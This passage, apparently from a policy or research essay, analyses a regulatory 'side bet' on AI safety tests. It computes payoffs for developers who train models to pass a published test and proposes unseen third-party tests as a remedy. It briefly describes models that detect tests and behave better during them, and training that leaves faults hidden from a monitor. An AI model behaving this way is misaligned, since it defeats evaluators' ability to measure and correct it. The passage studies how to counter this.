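Preparing a model for a known test weakens a bet in much the same way. Suppose a high-risk developer can spend 5 on training that cuts its model's chance of failing a published test from 30% to 12% without making the model any safer. If it reports "low" and takes the bet of 20 against 180, it expects to lose 4 on the bet, or 9 including the training, and it avoids safeguards costing 40. Honest developers also have a reason to prepare. A low-risk developer that spends 5 to cut its model's chance of failure from 10% to 4% expects to win 12 on the bet. If both types prepared,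 the gap between the winning and losing payoffs would have to grow from 200 to 500 to deter the high-risk developer from lying. A model that detects tests and behaves better in them can weaken the bet in the same way, even if its developer does not prepare it.

Hochberg (2026) similarly argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that penalising only the faults a monitor detects when training an AI model can favour hidden faults, and that a separate monitor not used in training can help distinguish fixed faults from hidden ones. For a side bet, the equivalent is a test the developer hasn't seen, run by someone else on a copy of the model that the developer can no longer change. If the regulator chose at random between the published test and a new one of equal difficulty, a high-risk developer that had prepared and then lied would lose 27, including the cost of preparing. If the regulator always used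 a new test, the developer would lose the full 40 on the bet plus the 5 it had spent on preparation.
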